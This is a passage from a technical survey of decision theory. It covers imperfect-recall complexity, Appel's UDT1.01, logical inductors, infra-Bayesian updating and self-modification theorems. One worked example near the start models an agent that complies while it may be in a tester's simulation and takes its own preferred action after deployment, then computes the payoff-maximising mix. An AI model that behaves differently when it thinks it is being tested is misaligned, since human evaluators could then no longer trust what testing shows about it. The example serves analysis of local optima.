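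The table shows how hard it is to find each kind of policy in a single-player game, according to Tewolde and colleagues (2024). Moderate precision lets the running time grow in proportion to a fixed power of 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error. High precision allows much less time for small errors, because the method must still work when ε shrinks exponentially.

| What the agent looks for | Moderate precision | High precision |
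|---|---|---|
| A policy that reaches a given expected utility | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| A policy that no change within one information set would improve | Polynomial time, if the number of actions is bounded | PLS-complete, if the number of actions is bounded |
| A KKT point | Polynomial time | CLS-complete |

PLS and CLS are classes of local search problems, over discrete and continuous spaces respectively. Researchers know of no fast method for the hardest problems in either class, but they believe CLS is the easier of the two.

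An agent with limited computing power can therefore find a policy that it has almost no reason to change one action at a time, but it generally cannot find the best policy, even roughly. The NP-completeness in the top row holds even when the agent only has to distinguish reaching a target from falling short of it by a tenth of the whole range of payoffs. The agent also cannot easily check whether a better policy exists. In 2023 Tewolde and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a game has any KKT point with at least a given expected utility.

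These are worst-case results, and some kinds of forgetting are easier to handle. Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2025), in *Simplifying imperfect recall games*, note that one-player games remain NP-hard to solve even if the player always knows whether it has been at this decision point before. But polynomial-time methods exist for games with "A-loss recall", in which a player's loss of information always traces back to forgetting its own actions. Gimbert and colleagues show that reordering the actions turns some other games into this type, so the same methods apply.

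Experimental results are also more encouraging than the worst case. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, compared a commercial global solver with several local methods on 61 problems, the largest with millions of nodes. The local methods can calculate every slope in one pass down the tree and one back up, which takes time proportional to the tree's size. The global solver finished on only 28 per cent of the problems. The main results list six problems for which it established the best value, and the local methods found that value in all six, usually in less than a second.

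The local methods differed in how often they matched the best value found by any method. Plain gradient ascent did so on 44 per cent of the problems. Regret matching, which favours actions in proportion to how much better they would have done so far, did so on about 70 per cent.

Local methods did less well on some randomly generated problems. On three of these, with between 24,000 and 42,000 nodes, the global solver ran out of time but had already found policies with values of 0.72, 1.00 and 0.69, while the best local method for each problem typically reached 0.68, 0.95 and 0.65. Tewolde and colleagues also constructed a problem in which their gradient and regret-matching methods all converge to a KKT point that is arbitrarily worse than the best policy.

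A poor local optimum appears even in a small example that they use to introduce their test problems. A tester may simulate an agent up to twice before deploying it, and simulates with probability 4/5. The agent gets 10 if it takes its preferred action after deployment and 1 if it takes the action the tester wants. If it ever takes its preferred action in a simulation, the game ends and it gets nothing. Suppose the tester decides afresh each time whether to simulate, and the agent takes the tester's action with probability g. Its expected payoff is

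(0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g²) × (10 − 9g).

At g = 0, the agent escapes testing one time in five and averages 2. The slope there is −0.2, so gradient ascent stays at 0. The best policy, with g at about 0.55, averages 2.43, and gradient ascent finds it from any starting point above about 0.02. An agent will therefore reach the best policy if it starts with a 3 per cent chance of taking the tester's action, but not if it starts with a 1 per cent chance.

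## Choosing which earlier self to defer to while still learning

The traveller in the earlier examples knew how much her willingness to pay would raise her chance of a lift. All her possible selves had the same table of influences, so they could never disagree about what an action did elsewhere. Most agents have to estimate their influences, and may revise the estimates several times before they act. If such an agent wants to do what an earlier self would have wanted, it has to decide which earlier self to defer to.

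### Observations that no plan covers

Appel counts any data that affects an agent's choice as an observation. An observation is plannable if the policy has an entry for it, as it does for each history of signals from the environment, and unplanned if it has none. Most unplanned observations are results of the agent's own reasoning. For example, the agent may estimate how its conduct in wartime affects the chance of war, or predict whether it would reveal a secret. Its choice of policy depends on these estimates and predictions, but the policy does not specify how to react to them.

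Putting everything into the prior does not solve the problem. A prior that covers complicated patterns, including those in the agent's own behaviour, takes a lot of calculation to use, and the agent learns each result only when it finishes the calculation.

The agent could instead add an entry to the policy for every possible result. Suppose the agent in the three-step tree makes one estimate before each action, to one decimal place between 0 and 1. Each estimate has 11 possible values, so the 7 decision points become 11 + 242 + 5,324 = 5,577. To choose a good policy for this larger tree, the agent must know how its action at each point influences what it observes at the others. Even in a locally affine environment, that takes at least 31 million numbers, compared with 56 for the original tree. The agent has to estimate these numbers too, and the enlarged policy has no entries for the results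 of those estimates. Adding them makes the tree larger again and requires further estimates, so the policy never covers all the reasoning needed to choose it.

Some of an agent's choices will therefore depend on things it did not plan for, and its selves may disagree. A self on one branch may calculate that an action helps another branch, while the self on that other branch calculates that the action does harm. If each relies on its own estimate, they can work against each other. Their common earlier self cannot foresee either calculation, so it can only treat their choices as partly random.

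### The case for waiting

Suppose two states are equally likely and the agent gets 1 if its action matches the state and 0 otherwise. It averages 0.5 if it chooses now, whatever it picks, and gets 1 if it waits until it knows the state.

Waiting has this advantage in general, as long as it costs nothing and does not change the probabilities. Let f(x, a) be the value of action a in state x. In every state, the best action for that state is worth at least as much as any action fixed in advance. Averaging over states gives

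E[maxₐ f(x, a)] ≥ maxₐ E[f(x, a)].

Partial information helps too. If the agent will get a clue that points to the right state 70 per cent of the time, waiting is worth 0.7, and the agent should wait unless the delay lowers that value by more than 0.2.

A plan can do as well as waiting if it covers what the agent might learn. "Choose red if you see red, and blue if you see blue" also yields 1, and the agent can adopt it today. Waiting does better only when the plan does not cover the useful information, such as a mathematical fact the agent has not yet worked out or a danger it has never thought of.

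A plan can also do better than waiting when the probabilities of the states depend on how the agent will choose, since the inequality assumes that they do not. In the hitchhiker's case, whether she reaches town depends on what she would do there.

By Appel's standard, an agent that cannot plan for everything should never do worse than it would have by fixing an action in advance and ignoring its unplanned observations. Otherwise, it would have reason to regret being able to think. It may still do worse than if it reacted ideally to all its information.

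### When committing now is worth more

To compare committing with waiting, let N(a) be the value that the agent now places on committing to action a. Let L(a) be the value that its later self will place on choosing a, if the agent waits. The argument for waiting then has two steps:

E[maxₐ L(a)] ≥ maxₐ E[L(a)] ≥ maxₐ N(a).

The first step is the inequality above. The second step holds if N(a) ≤ E[L(a)] for every action, meaning that the value of committing to an action now is at most the value the later self is expected to assign to that action. Appel calls this the most critical and dubious assumption in the argument.

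It fails against a rival that reacts only to visible commitments. Suppose the agent and a rival firm want the same contract, and the rival withdraws if it sees the agent commit to a price war but cannot predict what the agent will decide later. A price war is worth 0.9 if the agent commits to it now and 0.3 if it chooses it later, after the rival has decided to compete. Giving up the contract is worth 0.5 at either time. An agent that waits will give up and get 0.5, when it could have had 0.9 by committing. If the rival could predict the agent well, a visible commitment would make no difference, because the rival would respond the same way to an agent that was going to fight without having committed.

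If N(a) exceeds E[L(a)] by at most δ for every action, the agent loses at most δ by waiting. Here δ is 0.6 and the actual loss is 0.4. Waiting would still be right if the agent expected to learn enough to raise its average above 0.9.

Waiting can also be a mistake if the later self will predictably misjudge its options. Suppose two options are each worth 0.5, and the later self's estimate of each is equally likely to be 0.2 too high or 0.2 too low, independently of the other. If it picks the option with the higher estimate, that estimate averages 0.6, but the option is still worth only 0.5. An agent that trusted these estimates would turn down an offer of 0.55 that expires today. The case for waiting therefore requires the later self's estimates to be right on average even for the options it chooses.

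### Logical inductors and trust in later beliefs

Ordinary probability theory cannot describe an agent that learns by thinking, because it requires the agent to be certain of every logical consequence of what it knows. Someone who understands the definition of π would already have to know whether its 87,653rd digit is a 7. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) relaxes this requirement. It treats the probability of a mathematical statement as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A logical inductor revises these prices daily so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

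This corrects beliefs expressed as prices, such as the price of a share in "the nth digit of π is a 7". If the price stayed at 5 cents for digit after digit, a trader could keep buying shares that pay an average of 10 cents each. The price must therefore move towards 10 cents, unless some efficient method can predict the digits better.

Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm that sets such prices. It combines the traders' strategies into one and sets the prices on day n so that this combined trader can earn at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars from that day's trades, however the statements turn out. Its total profits therefore cannot exceed $1. Suitable prices always exist because traders' orders must vary continuously with prices.

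A logical inductor's beliefs about its own future are also prices. If it expected a share to be worth more next week, a trader could profit from the difference. In the limit, then, its present expectation of a quantity X equals its present expectation of what it will later expect:

E_now[X] ≈ E_now[E_later[X]].

Garrabrant and colleagues prove a stronger result that bears on waiting. Roughly, if the inductor supposes that it will later give a statement a probability above 95 per cent, it now gives the statement at least 95 per cent on that supposition. The agent in the noisy-estimates example lacked this property, since it could infer nothing about the option's value from an estimate of 0.7. An inductor learns to trust its later estimates even when it considers only the cases in which they are high.

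The trust has an exception for statements about the later belief itself. One example is the statement "next week I will give this statement a probability below one half". If next week's probability is exactly one half, the statement is false. An inductor that supposes this will happen therefore gives the statement a very low probability now, which disagrees with its later self. If it supposes only that the later probability will be extremely close to one half, it gives the statement a probability of roughly one half now.

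Appel reports that logical inductors come to believe that thinking for longer before choosing is better, at least when there are few actions and committing early has no special value. The second condition is still needed when an inductor trusts its later self, because self-trust only links estimates of the same quantity made at different times, and a price war the rival has foreseen has a different value from one it has not. An inductor could trust its later self completely, agree that a later price war would be worth 0.3, and still be right to commit now for 0.9.

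The results also hold only as time goes to infinity, and no algorithm can calculate how long an inductor needs before its trust is justified. Garrabrant and colleagues stress that their algorithm is not a method for making decisions, and it cannot direct its reasoning towards the questions that matter for a choice. They also have no guarantee that it gives sensible answers about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. An agent that is a known program may need such answers to evaluate the actions it won't take, because "this program outputs action B" is a false mathematical statement if the program outputs A.

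### Which earlier self to consult

UDT1.01 evaluates an action by adding up four terms. The first three are the action's causal effects on the agent's future, its retrocausal effects on the agent's past, and its acausal effects on other branches. The fourth corrects for cases in which an earlier self expected the later one to undervalue an early commitment. Appel did not plan this term, which appeared when the procedure was derived from a more general calculation.

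For causal effects, the agent uses its present beliefs. For retrocausal and acausal effects, it defers to the most recent earlier self that could still have committed it to a choice, had a view about what that commitment would achieve, and had not yet seen the result. For a retrocausal effect, this is the self that expected the present choice to affect what it was about to observe. For an acausal effect, it is the last self that did not know which branch the agent would be on.

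A coin game spread over a week shows why the agent should consult this self. On Monday, Omega announces that it will toss a coin on Friday morning, with the usual terms of $10 on tails and $100 on heads. Let p be the probability that Omega would pay an agent willing to hand over the $10. A policy of paying is worth 50p − 5 dollars, which is positive if p is above 0.1. The coin lands tails. Thursday evening's self was the last one that did not know the result, so the agent uses that self's estimate of p.

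Four other selves might seem to have a claim:

- The self that saw heads is on another branch and has no power to bind this one. There may also be no fact about what it believes. If the toss were replaced by a digit of π, for example, the agent would have to ask what it would think if π were different.
- Saturday's self will know more, but the agent doesn't have its beliefs yet.
- Friday's self just after the toss would regard the matter as settled and keep the money. Thursday's self would have wanted to rule out exactly that reasoning.
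- Monday's self would have left the decision to Thursday's, which would know more and could still commit.

Whether the agent defers to its Monday self or its Thursday self can decide whether it pays. Suppose Monday's self puts p at 0.5, which makes paying worth $20 on average. By Thursday, the agent has worked through Omega's source code and lowered p to 0.05, so paying is worth −$2.50 on average. A plan fixed on Monday would make the agent pay if that plan had no entry for what the agent might find in the code. UDT1.01 refuses, because it follows Monday's judgement only if Thursday's self would endorse it.

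The agent can still be bound by a belief that it now knows to be false. If Thursday's self puts p at 0.5 and the agent discovers on Friday afternoon that Omega never had any money, the acausal term still uses 0.5, so the agent pays $10 for a prize it could never have won. UDT1.01 makes the controlling judgement as recent as it can be without giving up the benefits of commitment, but that judgement can still be wrong. If the effect is on the first observation, the first self is still in control.

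Consulting a shared earlier self also reduces disagreement between branches. In the coin game, the selves that see heads and tails may later form different views of Omega, but both use Thursday's view when they consider their effects on each other.

### Promises that can be outweighed

UDT1.01 adds the four terms together, so no promise is absolute. A large enough causal effect can outweigh the other terms, even if the earlier self never considered that effect. In Appel's example, a promise made with one life at stake need not hold when the world is at stake. The agent will still keep the promise if it can find a way to save the world as well that sacrifices less than the promise is worth.

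The traveller's earlier figures roughly indicate the threshold. Beside the road, she calculated that being willing to pay was worth $440,800 to her because it improved her chances of getting a lift and help. She expected to reach town with probability 0.84. Paying is therefore still the better choice if her loss from paying, once she is in town, is less than $440,800 / 0.84, or about $525,000. Suppose she learns in town that she needs an emergency operation and has only the $10,000 to pay for it. She would die if she gave the money to the driver, and she values her life at $1 million, so she keeps it. If the hospital offers her credit for a $2,000 fee, she can have the operation and pay the driver too.

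If such exceptions are rare, allowing them only slightly lowers her chance of a lift. For example, if an emergency of this kind arises in 1 per cent of cases, a driver who predicts her accurately expects her to pay in the other 99 per cent, and her chance falls from 0.84 to about 0.833.

The correction for early commitment works in the same way. In the price war, a later self that compared only 0.3 with 0.5 would give up, even after announcing a commitment. If the rival expected that, the announcement would have no effect. Adding the missing 0.6 brings the value of fighting back to 0.9, so the agent carries out its commitment. Appel describes this correction only in words, but its exact form matters because the agent may never have made a visible commitment. In that case the rival has nothing to react to, and adding 0.6 would make the agent fight for 0.3 when it could have had 0.5.

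UDT1.01 measures every term except the causal one by influence. If total influence is limited, these terms can control only a limited share of the agent's choices, and the agent's present beliefs about the future probably control the rest.

### What Appel claims for the procedure

At each plannable history, the agent has a lottery over algorithms, and the selected algorithm uses the agent's unplanned observations to pick an action. Appel's optimality claim is that when the agent moves a tiny share of the probability in one of these lotteries to a new algorithm, choosing UDT1.01 always does at least as well as choosing any competitor, whatever the lotteries were to begin with.

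The competitors include algorithms that ignore all unplanned observations and always play the same action. For small changes at a single history, the claim would therefore meet Appel's standard that thinking should never leave an agent worse off than a fixed choice.

An algorithm can pass Appel's test and still miss a larger change that would be better. In the previous section's two-situation problem, an agent that expects to choose A in both situations loses by moving a little probability to B in one of them. An algorithm that keeps choosing A therefore passes the test, although choosing B in both would be better. UDT1.01 mostly works by calculating slopes once and playing the best action, and it can get stuck here in the same way as the simpler method it came from.

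The claim also depends on assumptions that Appel calls concerningly strong. One is that the agent's present estimate of an algorithm's value matches what it expects to calculate later. Appel supports this with a betting argument like those used for logical inductors. If the two numbers differed, a trader could buy at the lower price, sell at the higher one, and make a guaranteed profit.

### Why a logical inductor does not yet fit

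An agent running UDT1.01 needs to know what its earlier selves believed about situations they may never have considered. With two possible observations per step, there are about 10¹⁵ possible histories after fifty steps, and no earlier self could have stored a belief about each. An earlier self's beliefs therefore have to be an algorithm that can answer a question when it comes up.

The earlier self only has to estimate how each later action affects its own expected utility and the probability of its next observation. For example, it can believe that keeping secrets is generally better, even when revealing one looks useful, without knowing in which situations secrecy helps. In the ten-step tree, a complete table of influences took 1,047,552 numbers. The ten selves along any one path need only about 2,000 in total for the effects on expected utility, and about as many again for the effects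 on probability.

An algorithm that answers on demand might think for so long that it no longer represents the earlier self. Appel tests this with counterlogical mugging, a version of the coin game in which Omega uses the parity of a digit of π instead of a coin toss. Omega asks for $10 because the trillionth digit is even, and claims it would have paid $100 if the digit had been odd. An earlier self that could not calculate the digit would have wanted to pay. But if Omega uses the third digit, which anyone can recall, the agent might as well keep its money.

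Appel separates the two cases by letting the earlier self think for a time proportional to the question's length. "Trillionth" adds only a few digits to the question, so the earlier self gets slightly more time, but far too little to calculate the answer, and the agent pays. If Omega instead asks about the parity of the number 206,892,346, the earlier self sees at once that it is even, and the agent refuses. A reader of Appel's posts objected that the difficulty of the calculation is irrelevant, and that the agent should ask whether Omega did the calculation beforehand and would really have paid. Doubts about Omega do affect whether paying is worthwhile, as p did in the week-long game, but the agent still has to decide which self's doubts to use.

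A standard logical inductor cannot answer such questions one at a time. Traders may base an order for one statement on the price of any other, so the algorithm must compute all the day's prices together. The number of statements it prices on day n also grows only as a power of n, while the number of possible histories grows exponentially.

In Appel's solution, statements of length n are on floor n of a hotel with infinitely many floors. Traders start at the bottom with a limited amount of money and work upwards. On each floor, they can use prices only from that floor or below, and only from today or earlier, to decide how much money to leave there and how much to carry up. Each price depends on finitely many others, so a later self can calculate what an earlier one would have thought about any statement. Traders can't overspend, because they bet only with the money they have brought.

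Appel explains in detail why this version still does not work inside UDT1.01. The betting argument for optimality requires traders to correct the price of a short statement about present value by looking at longer statements about later calculations, but the hotel's rules forbid this beyond some finite floor. The agent can realise, when asked, that a situation would turn out well, but this does not change its earlier overall estimate.

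Influence is a more serious problem for early commitments. A trader can push a price to an extreme with a fraction of a cent if no one bets against them, so traders who are wrong can make the market imply, at almost no cost, that the agent's actions have large influences in a great many situations. Total influence is then unlimited, and the agent may permanently lock in bad decisions. Appel suggests an auction in which traders would have to put down real money to claim that an action matters, but has not worked out how to build one. The traders' funds would limit the total influence they could claim on any one day.

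The prices of very long statements can also be unreliable. A trader that keeps moving money to longer statements may never get it back, while one that holds back enough to stay safe has almost nothing left to trade on the longest ones. A more patient trader can then set bad prices there. An early self's beliefs about the extremely distant future are therefore likely to be worthless, even if the market works well for the near future. Appel concludes that influence must shrink fast enough for distant selves to ignore those beliefs and consult a more recent self.

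Appel, who posts as Diffractor, invited others to continue the work, and the sequence is unfinished. It is dated 31 March 2024, and the third post followed on 12 April. In December 2025, the contents page still listed only five posts, and the promised algorithm had not appeared. Without the later posts, other researchers cannot check the optimality proof or see exactly how the four terms fit together.

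## Keeping later choices in agreement with the original plan

UDT1.01 handles disagreement between an agent's selves by choosing which of them to consult. Other researchers have looked for conditions under which the selves would agree anyway. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel changed what an agent keeps when it updates, so that its later preferences always match its original plan. Abram Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport asked when an updateless agent would not want to rewrite itself. But an agent can agree with a bad original plan, so it also matters how far each approach lets later knowledge change the agent's actions.

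### An urn that reverses a plan

In an ordinary decision problem, an agent with a single prior can update on what it sees and still want to carry out its original plan, but an agent with several priors may no longer want to after it updates.

Suppose an urn contains 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball at random. If it is yellow, the agent gets 1. Otherwise the agent learns only that the ball is not yellow, and then has to bet on red or black, getting 1 if the bet is right.

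Let θ be the chance of drawing a black ball, which can be anything from 0 to 2/3. The chance of red is 1/3 and the chance of yellow is 2/3 − θ. The agent has no grounds for thinking one value of θ likelier than another, so it judges each plan by its worst case, a rule that economists call maxmin expected utility. Before the draw, the two plans are worth

black: θ + (2/3 − θ) = 2/3,
red: 1/3 + (2/3 − θ) = 1 − θ.

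The agent plans to bet on black because that plan is worth 2/3 whatever the urn contains, while the plan to bet on red could be worth as little as 1/3.

Now the agent hears "not yellow" and updates each prior separately. The chance of black becomes θ/(θ + 1/3), which can be as low as 0. The chance of red is never below 1/3, so the agent switches to red.

This happens because an urn with no black balls is now the worst case for a bet on black. Before the draw, this urn did not lower the plan's expected payoff, because it holds the most yellow balls and yellow pays 1. Updating each prior separately leaves out that compensation.

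*Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity* (Siniscalchi, 2010) studies the same problem with different colours and adds a safe option. Before the draw, the agent can exchange the bet for one that pays 1 if the ball is yellow and 1/2 otherwise. The worst case is then 1/2. An agent that foresees its switch to red compares 1/2 with 1/3 and takes the safe option, although betting on black would have guaranteed 2/3. Economists call this consistent planning, which means choosing the best plan among those one will actually follow.

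A consistent planner may even refuse free information. If this agent had to name a colour before hearing anything, it would name black and be sure of 2/3, so it would give up to 1/3 to avoid hearing "not yellow" before it bets. The earlier argument that waiting never hurts assumed an agent that averages over a single probability distribution, and it does not apply to one that judges options by their worst case.

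Siniscalchi traces the problem to a violation of Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle. Under this principle, a comparison between two bets should not depend on what they pay in the cases where they pay the same. Both plans pay 1 on yellow. But if they both paid y instead, with y between 0 and 1, the black plan would guarantee 2y/3 and the red plan 1/3, so black would be better only when y is above one half. Daniel Ellsberg found this pattern in most people's choices. They prefer betting on red to betting on black, but prefer betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow".

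*Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (2014) finds that, in general, there is no single right way to update a set of priors. The plan with the best worst case may prescribe one action for an observation, while a different action has the best worst case after conditioning on that observation.

### What the infra-Bayesian update keeps

Kosoy and Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for agents that cannot hold any hypothesis complex enough to describe their world fully. Writing as Diffractor and Vanessa, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), they point out that such an agent may still learn some property of the world, such as "every other bit is a 0". The corresponding hypothesis is the set of all environments with that property. The agent judges each policy by its lowest expected utility across that set.

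When the agent reaches a history h, it updates each environment to three things:

- λ, the chance of getting to h;
- the environment from h onwards, updated in the usual way;
- b, the expected utility from the branches in which h does not occur, already multiplied by their probability.

If V is the expected utility from h onwards, the agent values an action in that environment at λV + b. After a further observation, it multiplies λ by the chance of that observation and adds the contribution of the newly excluded branches to b. It then rescales all the values together, which does not change their ranking.

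For the urn, h is "not yellow", λ is 1/3 + θ and b is 2/3 − θ. The last two columns of the table give λV + b for each bet.

| Black balls in the urn | λ | b | Bet on red | Bet on black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 30 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 60 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The worst case is 1/3 for red and 2/3 for black, exactly as before the draw, so the agent still bets on black.

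The same is true of any set of environments. In each environment, λV + b is the original expected utility, split into the part that runs through h and the part that doesn't. The observation therefore changes neither the worst-case expected utility over the set nor the ranking of the agent's options.

To calculate b, the agent has to know what it would have done on the other branches. Diffractor and Vanessa illustrate this with a fair coin. The agent, which does not randomise, sees how the coin lands and then says "heads" or "tails". In the first environment, it gets 1 if it names the side it sees and 0 otherwise. In the second, it gets 0.5 on tails whatever it says, but on heads it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

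Suppose the coin lands heads. On its own, this situation is a tie, because each answer earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. But if the agent would have said "tails" on tails, b is 0.5 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second. Saying "heads" is then worth 1 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second, while saying "tails" is worth 0.5 and 0.75, so the agent should say "tails", which has the better worst case. If the agent would have said "heads" on tails, b is 0 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second. Saying "heads" is then worth 0.5 and 0.25, while saying "tails" is worth 0 and 0.75, so the agent should say "heads" for the same reason.

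In *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?*, Wakker (1997) had already argued that if an agent's preferences after an event depend on what would have happened otherwise, they must also depend on what the agent would have decided otherwise.

Errors about those other branches remain in b. Suppose the agent calculated b on the assumption that yellow pays 1, then learns after the draw that yellow would have paid only 0.4. With the correct figure, it would originally have planned to bet on red. If it keeps the old b, it still bets on black because of a payment that was never on offer and that it could no longer receive.

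### When the old plan stops mattering

If the set contains only one environment, λ and b are the earlier P(h) and R. The agent then chooses as an ordinary updating agent would, unless its action changes one of them. Aryal and colleagues checked this in four simulated problems in which an agent learns which of two arms gives a reward more often. Their infra-Bayesian agent, given a single probability measure, behaved exactly like a Bayesian one.

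λ and b can therefore change a choice only if the agent has more than one environment in its set. In this sense, the old plan binds the agent through the ambiguity that remains. An agent that knew from the start that the urn held 20 black balls would bet on red after hearing "not yellow", because 30 of the 50 balls that are not yellow are red.

The case is less simple if the agent learns the number of black balls later. Suppose an honest witness announces just before the draw that there are 20. This rules out the other urns, so their λ is now 0, but they stay in the set as fixed amounts b. If the agent would have made the best bet in each of them, b is 2/3 for every urn with 30 or more black balls. In the real urn, the red plan is worth 7/9 and the black plan 2/3. But the worst case over the whole set is 2/3 for both plans, so the update leaves the agent indifferent between them.

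Had the witness announced 50 black balls, red would have been worth only 4/9 and the agent would have bet on black. The agent therefore uses the evidence to avoid doing worse than its original guarantee, but has no reason to do better. It could break such ties by considering only environments that are still possible. Its earlier self would not object, since it was indifferent between the tied options.

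Another remedy is to give ordinary prior weights to several hypotheses, each of which is a set of environments. The agent scores each option by the weighted sum of its worst-case values under these hypotheses. A hypothesis ruled out by the evidence adds the same amount to every option's score, so it no longer affects the choice. Early judgements then lose influence as evidence accumulates, as they do for a Bayesian agent, except where a surviving hypothesis is itself ambiguous.

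Within such a hypothesis, the agent may never learn. In one of Aryal and colleagues' experiments, an unknown mechanism resets the chances of reward at every step. The first arm gives a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm because its worst case is better, and it would not switch even if the first arm kept giving more reward. Aryal and colleagues consider this correct, since an adversary might be making the first arm look attractive. But if the probabilities were fixed at 0.7 and 0.4, the agent would get an average of 0.3 less reward per step than the first arm would give, for as long as it played.

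A second experiment shows when this caution helps and when it hurts. One arm gives a reward with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but in a risky world the better arm sometimes carries a penalty of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent treats whether the world is safe or risky as ambiguous. Regret is measured against the best policy for an agent that knows which world it is in. When 99 per cent of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had a median regret of 9.6, while a Bayesian agent that put the chance of a risky world at 1 per cent had a median regret of about 610. When only 1 per cent of worlds were risky, the Bayesian agent's prior was correct and its median regret was 0.4. The infra-Bayesian agent's was 39.6, equal to the regret from choosing the worse arm 99 times in a safe world.

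### Representing a predictor

The environments in these sets respond only to what the agent does, so they seem unable to describe Omega, who responds to what the agent would do. Diffractor and Vanessa get around this with the Nirvana trick. They include one environment for each prediction Omega could make, and add a rule that an agent who contradicts the prediction goes to Nirvana and receives infinite reward. An environment where that can happen is never the worst case, so the agent evaluates each policy as if Omega had predicted it correctly.

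In counterfactual mugging, the remaining ambiguity is about what Omega predicted, so the set contains one environment in which it predicted payment and one in which it predicted refusal. After tails, λ is 1/2 in both, and b, the contribution from the heads branch, is $50 in the first and zero in the second. Paying is worth −5 + 50 = $45 in the first environment and an infinite amount in the second, so its worst case is $45. Refusing is worth an infinite amount in the first and nothing in the second, so its worst case is zero. The agent therefore pays, as it would have planned to before the toss.

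This version of the trick works only if the agent has some chance of contradicting a wrong prediction. If a perfect driver has predicted that the hitchhiker will refuse to pay, he leaves her in the desert, where she can't prove him wrong. That environment is the worst case for both policies, so she has no reason to prefer paying. If the driver picks her up by mistake 1 per cent of the time, the infinite reward makes her pay. The full theory can also describe the possible results of each policy directly, without listing environments.

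Diffractor and Vanessa also propose a finite reward, which fits learning theory better but covers fewer problems. Suppose Nirvana and reaching town with her money are each worth 1. With a 1 per cent error rate, paying and refusing are both worth 0.01 in the worst case, so she is again indifferent.

### How economists restore agreement

Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider avoid the urn's reversal by requiring the set of priors to be rectangular. In a rectangular set, combining any prior's chance of "not yellow" with any other's chance of red given "not yellow" produces a result that is also in the set. The agent can then update each prior separately, and its worst-case choice will still match its plan.

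The urn's original set is not rectangular. The chance of "not yellow" ranges from 1/3 to 1, and so does the chance of red once yellow is ruled out. Their product is always 1/3, so one falls as the other rises. Making the set rectangular adds every other combination of these values, including an urn that contains only red balls. Before the draw, the black plan now has a worst case of 0 and the red plan a worst case of 1/3, so the agent plans to bet on red and later does so.

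The agent has become consistent by changing its original plan to match its later choice. The drawback is that it now allows for a chance of red anywhere from 1/9 to 1, although it knows that exactly a third of the balls are red. In the actual urn, this reduces its guarantee from 2/3 to 1/3.

Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff instead keep the original plan and adjust the update to fit it. After learning that the ball is not yellow, the agent discards enough priors for black to remain at least as good as red. In the urn problem, it can keep every urn with 15 or more black balls. Black's worst case is then 15/45 and red's is 30/90, both 1/3, so the agent has no reason to abandon its plan. If yellow had paid nothing, the plan would have been to bet on red, and the agent could have kept every urn. The agent's beliefs after the same observation therefore depend on what it planned.

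The beliefs also depend on which options are available. Suppose the agent can choose its colour by tossing a coin, which gives it an even chance of winning whatever the urn contains. Betting on black must then give at least a 1/2 chance of winning in the worst case, so the agent must discard every urn with fewer than 30 black balls. The infra-Bayesian update doesn't need this adjustment, because it keeps every environment and the payoffs from branches that can no longer occur.

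These differences affect whether the agent can abandon its earlier judgements. With a rectangular set, a later self acts on its own updated beliefs, and the earlier self plans around that. The agent never has to honour a judgement it no longer shares, but it loses plans like the bet on black, which are valuable because one branch makes up for another. The other two methods preserve such plans, even if the original set of priors was badly chosen.

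### Agents with no wish to rewrite themselves

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport study an agent that can edit its own future behaviour. They say that a set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them. The properties then repeat from one moment to the next, like tiles on a floor.

Earlier researchers studied agents that must prove their actions meet some standard. Such an agent has trouble trusting a successor that reasons as it does, because Löb's theorem prevents a consistent formal system from proving in general that whatever it proves is true. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the theorem does not apply to probabilistic reasoning, and Demski and colleagues build on his observation.

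In their model, a self-modifying action does something in the present and also fixes what the agent will do in other situations. Each such action has an ordinary version that looks the same from outside. For example, a robot might rewire itself with a soldering iron or only pretend to. They replace every self-modification with its ordinary version, write the forced actions directly into the policy, and call the result the effective policy.

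The first theorem concerns UDT1.1, which chooses a whole policy at the start. The theorem assumes that a policy's utility depends only on its effective behaviour, so nobody rewards or punishes an agent for how it reaches its decisions. A policy that includes self-modification then has the same utility as its effective policy, which includes none, so UDT1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself.

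This holds for any prior, however bad. In the earlier example of Omega's list of required actions, UDT1.1 complies for all 100 steps of its life. Rewriting itself to disobey would be worth no more to it than disobeying directly, so it leaves itself unchanged, even on a branch where it has seen proof that there is no list.

### Trusting choices that are still unknown

Demski and colleagues find the first theorem unsatisfying because an agent that chooses everything at once has no later self to trust. They want a result that respects the Vingean principle that an agent may have to trust a successor whose actions it cannot predict. So they turn to UDT1.0, which chooses one action at a time.

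An agent using UDT1.0 can have a reason to modify itself. In the two-situation problem, an agent that expects to choose A in the other situation also chooses A in this one, and gets 1. It would get 2 if it could choose B now and also force itself to choose B in the other situation. Self-modification would let it switch both choices to B, which it cannot do by changing one action at a time.

Their second theorem rules out such cases by assuming that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of its actions, judged individually, is also at least as good as the agent's own action. The agent then has no reason to modify itself. Demski and colleagues call the assumption bold and unjustifiable, since it amounts to the agent believing that its decisions are good.

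The third theorem replaces it with assumptions about how the agent reasons:

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Limited self-modification | A self-modifying action changes one action in one other situation, and cannot force a further self-modification. |
| Fine-grained fairness | Modifying itself is worth the same as taking the ordinary version of the action when the forced action is already part of the policy. |
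| Faith in joint argmax | If the agent leaves the other action to its own search for the best pair, it expects at least as much as the best pair is worth. |
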